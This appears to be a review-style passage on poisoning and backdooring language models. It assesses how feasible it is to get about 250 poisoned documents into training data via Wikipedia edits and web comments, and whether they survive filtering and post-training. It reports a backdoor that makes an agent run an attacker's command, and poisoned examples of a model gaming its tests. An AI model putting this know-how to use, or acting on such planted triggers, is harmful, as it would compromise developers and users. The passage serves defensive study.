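Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger training set gives attackers more places to plant text while the number of poisoned documents they need hardly rises. But a real attack works only if the developer collects the attacker's text, the text passes the developer's filters, the model learns the planted behaviour, and the behaviour survives post-training. Of these steps, the study measured only the learning at scale. The researchers added the poisoned documents to the training data themselves, and their main experiment stopped before post-training.

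A simple formula shows how dataset size affects the argument. If a model needs $k$ poisoned documents, and each page that an attacker targets has a probability $p$ of carrying poison into the final training data, then the attacker must target about

$$M = \frac{k}{p}$$

pages. Dataset size matters only if it changes $k$ or $p$. The study found that $k$ barely changes. A bigger dataset raises $p$ if the developer builds it by copying more of the web, but not if the extra text comes from licensed books or from other models. The evidence is therefore better for the claim that attacks do not get harder with scale than for the claim that they get easier.

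### Getting text collected

Wikipedia is the best-studied target. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined the copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but each copy keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied. Without making any edits themselves, the researchers used 18 months of edit records to estimate how closely an attacker could predict when an article would be copied and how long bad edits last. About 32% of the corrections took more than an hour. The researchers estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits could end up in the copy, and Zhang and colleagues relied on this figure.

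When the study came out, Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks of the Turing Institute told readers, in remarks quoted by The Independent, that it would be "relatively easy" to create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles. Keeping them in place would be harder. At a success rate of 6.5%, an attacker would have to make about 3,850 edits to leave 250 in one copy of Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues expected edit limits and IP address bans to keep a real attacker below their estimate. But they allowed only one attempt per article, and a persistent attacker could try again. Smaller Wikipedias may also be more exposed. Of the 35 other languages they examined, 22 were easier to poison than English, and the highest success rate was 25.3%.

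Wikipedia is only a small part of most training sets, however. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections across the wider web. They sampled pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and inserted poisoned comments into their own copies of the pages. Then they ran the copies through the tools that produced an open training set called Dolma 3. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of pages, the text extractor kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters. Multiplying the three gives the chance that a randomly chosen page ends up carrying poison into the training data:

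$$p = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to target about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages and consider targeting that many feasible with automated posting.

That range probably overstates the attacker's work in one way, because an attacker would skip the 96.6% of pages without comments. About 6,300 successfully posted comments would then be enough. But the simulation left out spam filters and moderators, and fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people comment without an account.

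The bigger problem is that nobody has shown that 250 short comments can plant a backdoor. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens, roughly thirty times as much text. Longer comments would change each page more and might not pass the filters.

Anthropic also regards access as the attacker's main difficulty. It points out that an attacker who could guarantee that a single page is included could make that page longer. The study did not test whether one long page is as effective as many short ones.

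### Passing the filters

An obvious objection to the study is that gibberish is easy to filter out, and results from Graf and colleagues largely support it. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf's team rewrote poisoned pages this way, the gibberish survived in only 1.2% of documents. For an attack meant to unlock harmful answers, the trigger survived in 6.7%.

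False claims written in fluent prose survived much more often. Assertions that one company was better than its rival survived rewriting in 65.3% of documents. The objection therefore applies to the study's main backdoor, but not to poisoning in general. Attackers may have limited ability to improve these odds, though. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 repeatedly revise poisoned comments, with feedback on which ones had passed the filters, the survival rate did not rise significantly.

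A near-constant poison count also makes filtering harder, because a filter has to keep the number of poisoned documents that get through below a fixed threshold. If 25,000 poisoned documents reach a filter that removes 99% of them, 250 still get through, however large the dataset is. Hu and colleagues therefore argue that filters would have to catch nearly every poisoned document.

### Learning the behaviour

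Graf and colleagues also trained models on poisoned data, and their results are a rough independent check on the 2025 finding. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poisoned text favoured one company over a rival and used no trigger. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to statements favouring that company, compared with an unpoisoned model of the same size.

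They set the amount of poison as a share of the training data, but multiplying that share by each dataset's size gives the number of poisoned tokens. The table pairs models trained on similar numbers of poisoned tokens but at shares that differ tenfold.

| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model | Rise in preference | Larger model | Rise in preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 260,000 to 280,000 | 65 million, 0.01% | 9.5 points | 709 million, 0.001% | 11.1 points |
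| about 520,000 to 600,000 | 150 million, 0.01% | 16.0 points | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | 11.2 points |
| about 2.6 to 2.8 million | 65 million, 0.1% | 18.6 points | 709 million, 0.01% | 17.6 points |
| about 5.2 to 6 million | 150 million, 0.1% | 20.1 points | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | 18.7 points |

In three of the four rows, the two models differ by less than two points. The second row fits less well and may reflect some dilution. The last two rows are weaker evidence because the effect levels off at about 20 points. If the share of poisoned data determined the effect, models with the same share should show the same effect, but at 0.001% the effect grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest.

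Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) replicated the fine-tuning result more directly in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*. They found that about 32 poisoned examples were enough to compromise a model that screens requests for harmful content, at three training-set sizes from about 8,000 to 33,000 examples.

Critics also objected that producing gibberish is a trivial behaviour, and later evidence supports them. Hu and colleagues tried to make an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer) run an attacker's command. They trained five models, in three sizes up to 4 billion parameters, with 250 poisoned documents each. None of the five ran the command after post-training.

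Their documents were only about 200 tokens long, which makes the comparison slightly unfair. But 2,500 of them contain about 500,000 tokens, more than the 420,000 in the 2025 study's 250 documents, and they still worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000 documents, the rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and they are too erratic to show how many documents the behaviour needs or whether that number stays constant. The models had also been through post-training, so it is unclear whether they failed to learn the behaviour or lost it later.

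The number of poisoned samples needed showed no sign of rising over a 22-fold increase in model size. This is the best reply to another possible objection, that 13 billion parameters is small by commercial standards. Neither of these 2026 pretraining studies tested a larger model, as their largest had 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters.

### Surviving post-training

Hu and colleagues used far more poison in their main experiment, 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset. This was probably about 500,000 documents, since they used 50,000 at a tenth of that rate. They then post-trained the models on clean data, teaching them to follow instructions, prefer safe answers and carry out command-line tasks.

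The 4-billion-parameter model's 93% success rate is the share of prompts for which it produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt averaged 50.9%, ranging from 37% to 62% across three training runs. The single-attempt average, rather than the 93%, is comparable with most other reported success rates.

Both figures are for a trigger that ordinary requests might contain by chance. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to insert into the agent's input, the rates were 10.5% over 32 attempts and 1.8% for a single attempt.

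Hu and colleagues defend the 32-attempt measure by arguing that a widely used agent would encounter the trigger many times, and an attacker needs only one success. But if every attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of success, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed about 44% of the time. The actual figure was 10.5%, which means the successes were concentrated in a minority of prompts, so repeating the same request would often achieve nothing.

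Even so, the experiment shows that a harmful backdoor can survive full, clean post-training, which the 2025 study had not shown. With the more effective trigger, post-training even raised the 32-attempt rate, from an average of 30% after pretraining to 92% after the models were trained to follow instructions, apparently because that training taught them the format agents use to give commands. The rate barely changed in the later stages. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, and on a separate set of ordinary command-line requests they never produced the attacker's command after post-training. The research team included Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, who also worked on the 2025 study.

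Graf and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Instruction training removed most of the bias they had planted, and it removed more from larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%. One plausible reason is that their poison had no trigger, so the bias affected ordinary answers, which clean training could correct. A backdoor is not activated during clean training, so there is less to correct. The two studies also differ in model size, amount of poison and post-training method, so this explanation is untested.

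### Defences

Souly and colleagues recommend research on filtering data before training, finding backdoors in finished models, and removing them through further training on clean data. Other researchers have made more specific proposals for each stage.

Carlini and colleagues suggested copying Wikipedia articles in random order over a longer period, so that attackers could not predict when a given article would be copied, or holding each copy back while trusted editors corrected it. They estimated that editors would undo 90% of vandalism within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes. They reported the weakness to Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, before publishing. The web as a whole is harder to protect because it has no trusted editors, and the best they could suggest was to trust only information that appears on many separate sites.

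Graf and colleagues propose removing comments before training or filtering them separately from the rest of the page. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare successive copies of a page to spot new comments. Website owners could help by requiring accounts and limiting how often people can post.

Hu and colleagues doubt that any filter will catch everything, so they favour controlling what an agent can do. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs and require human approval for risky commands. These measures work even if no one has found the poison or knows the trigger, but they protect only against harmful actions, so they would not stop a chatbot from giving biased advice.

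Checking datasets one at a time has a weakness, because Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples can help create a backdoor. With sets of 30,000 number lists, the trigger never made their model answer in German when every list was poisoned, but did so 59% of the time when 30% of the lists were poisoned.

They found a smaller effect when they tested a more worrying behaviour. Their poisoned examples showed a model gaming its tests under a prompt that told it to care only about passing. A model fine-tuned only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, about the same as the original model. When the poisoned examples made up 20% of a mixture with clean ones, the rate rose to 15.7% under that prompt but did not change under an ordinary one.

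A developer who tested a suspect dataset by training a model on it alone could therefore approve data that creates a backdoor when combined with the rest of the training data, so the test has to use the full mixture. The experiments were small fine-tuning runs and used a much higher proportion of poison than an outside attacker could expect to achieve in pretraining. The effect also has limits, since a different model learned to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned lists even without any clean ones.

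### Publication and reception

In an ethics statement, Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their paper could encourage attackers. They published it because the attacks they used were already in the literature, they released no code or data, and they had not demonstrated a complete attack that survived realistic post-training. They also argue that the information helps defenders more, because an attacker must commit to the poisoned documents before the developer inspects the data and the trained model. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for the same reason. Developers have this advantage only if they can recognise poison, which looks harder after the 2026 experiments with fluent text and mixed datasets.

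Anthropic's announcement limited the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects, and left larger models and more harmful behaviours as open questions. Much of the coverage dropped these limits. The headline in the trade publication The Stack, *LLMs can be trivially backdoored*, omitted them. Another headline, on a forum thread, referred to a handful of samples poisoning "Any Size LLM". In the Physics Forums thread *How Vulnerable Are Large Language Models to Malicious Data Poisoning?*, a user sharing a news story wrote that 250 documents could compromise "even the largest models".

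The researchers had encouraged some of this themselves. Davies and Gal said that 250 documents could produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume", and Mavroudis and Hicks used similar words. The AI Security Institute was more careful, claiming only that the attack had worked on every model the team tested.
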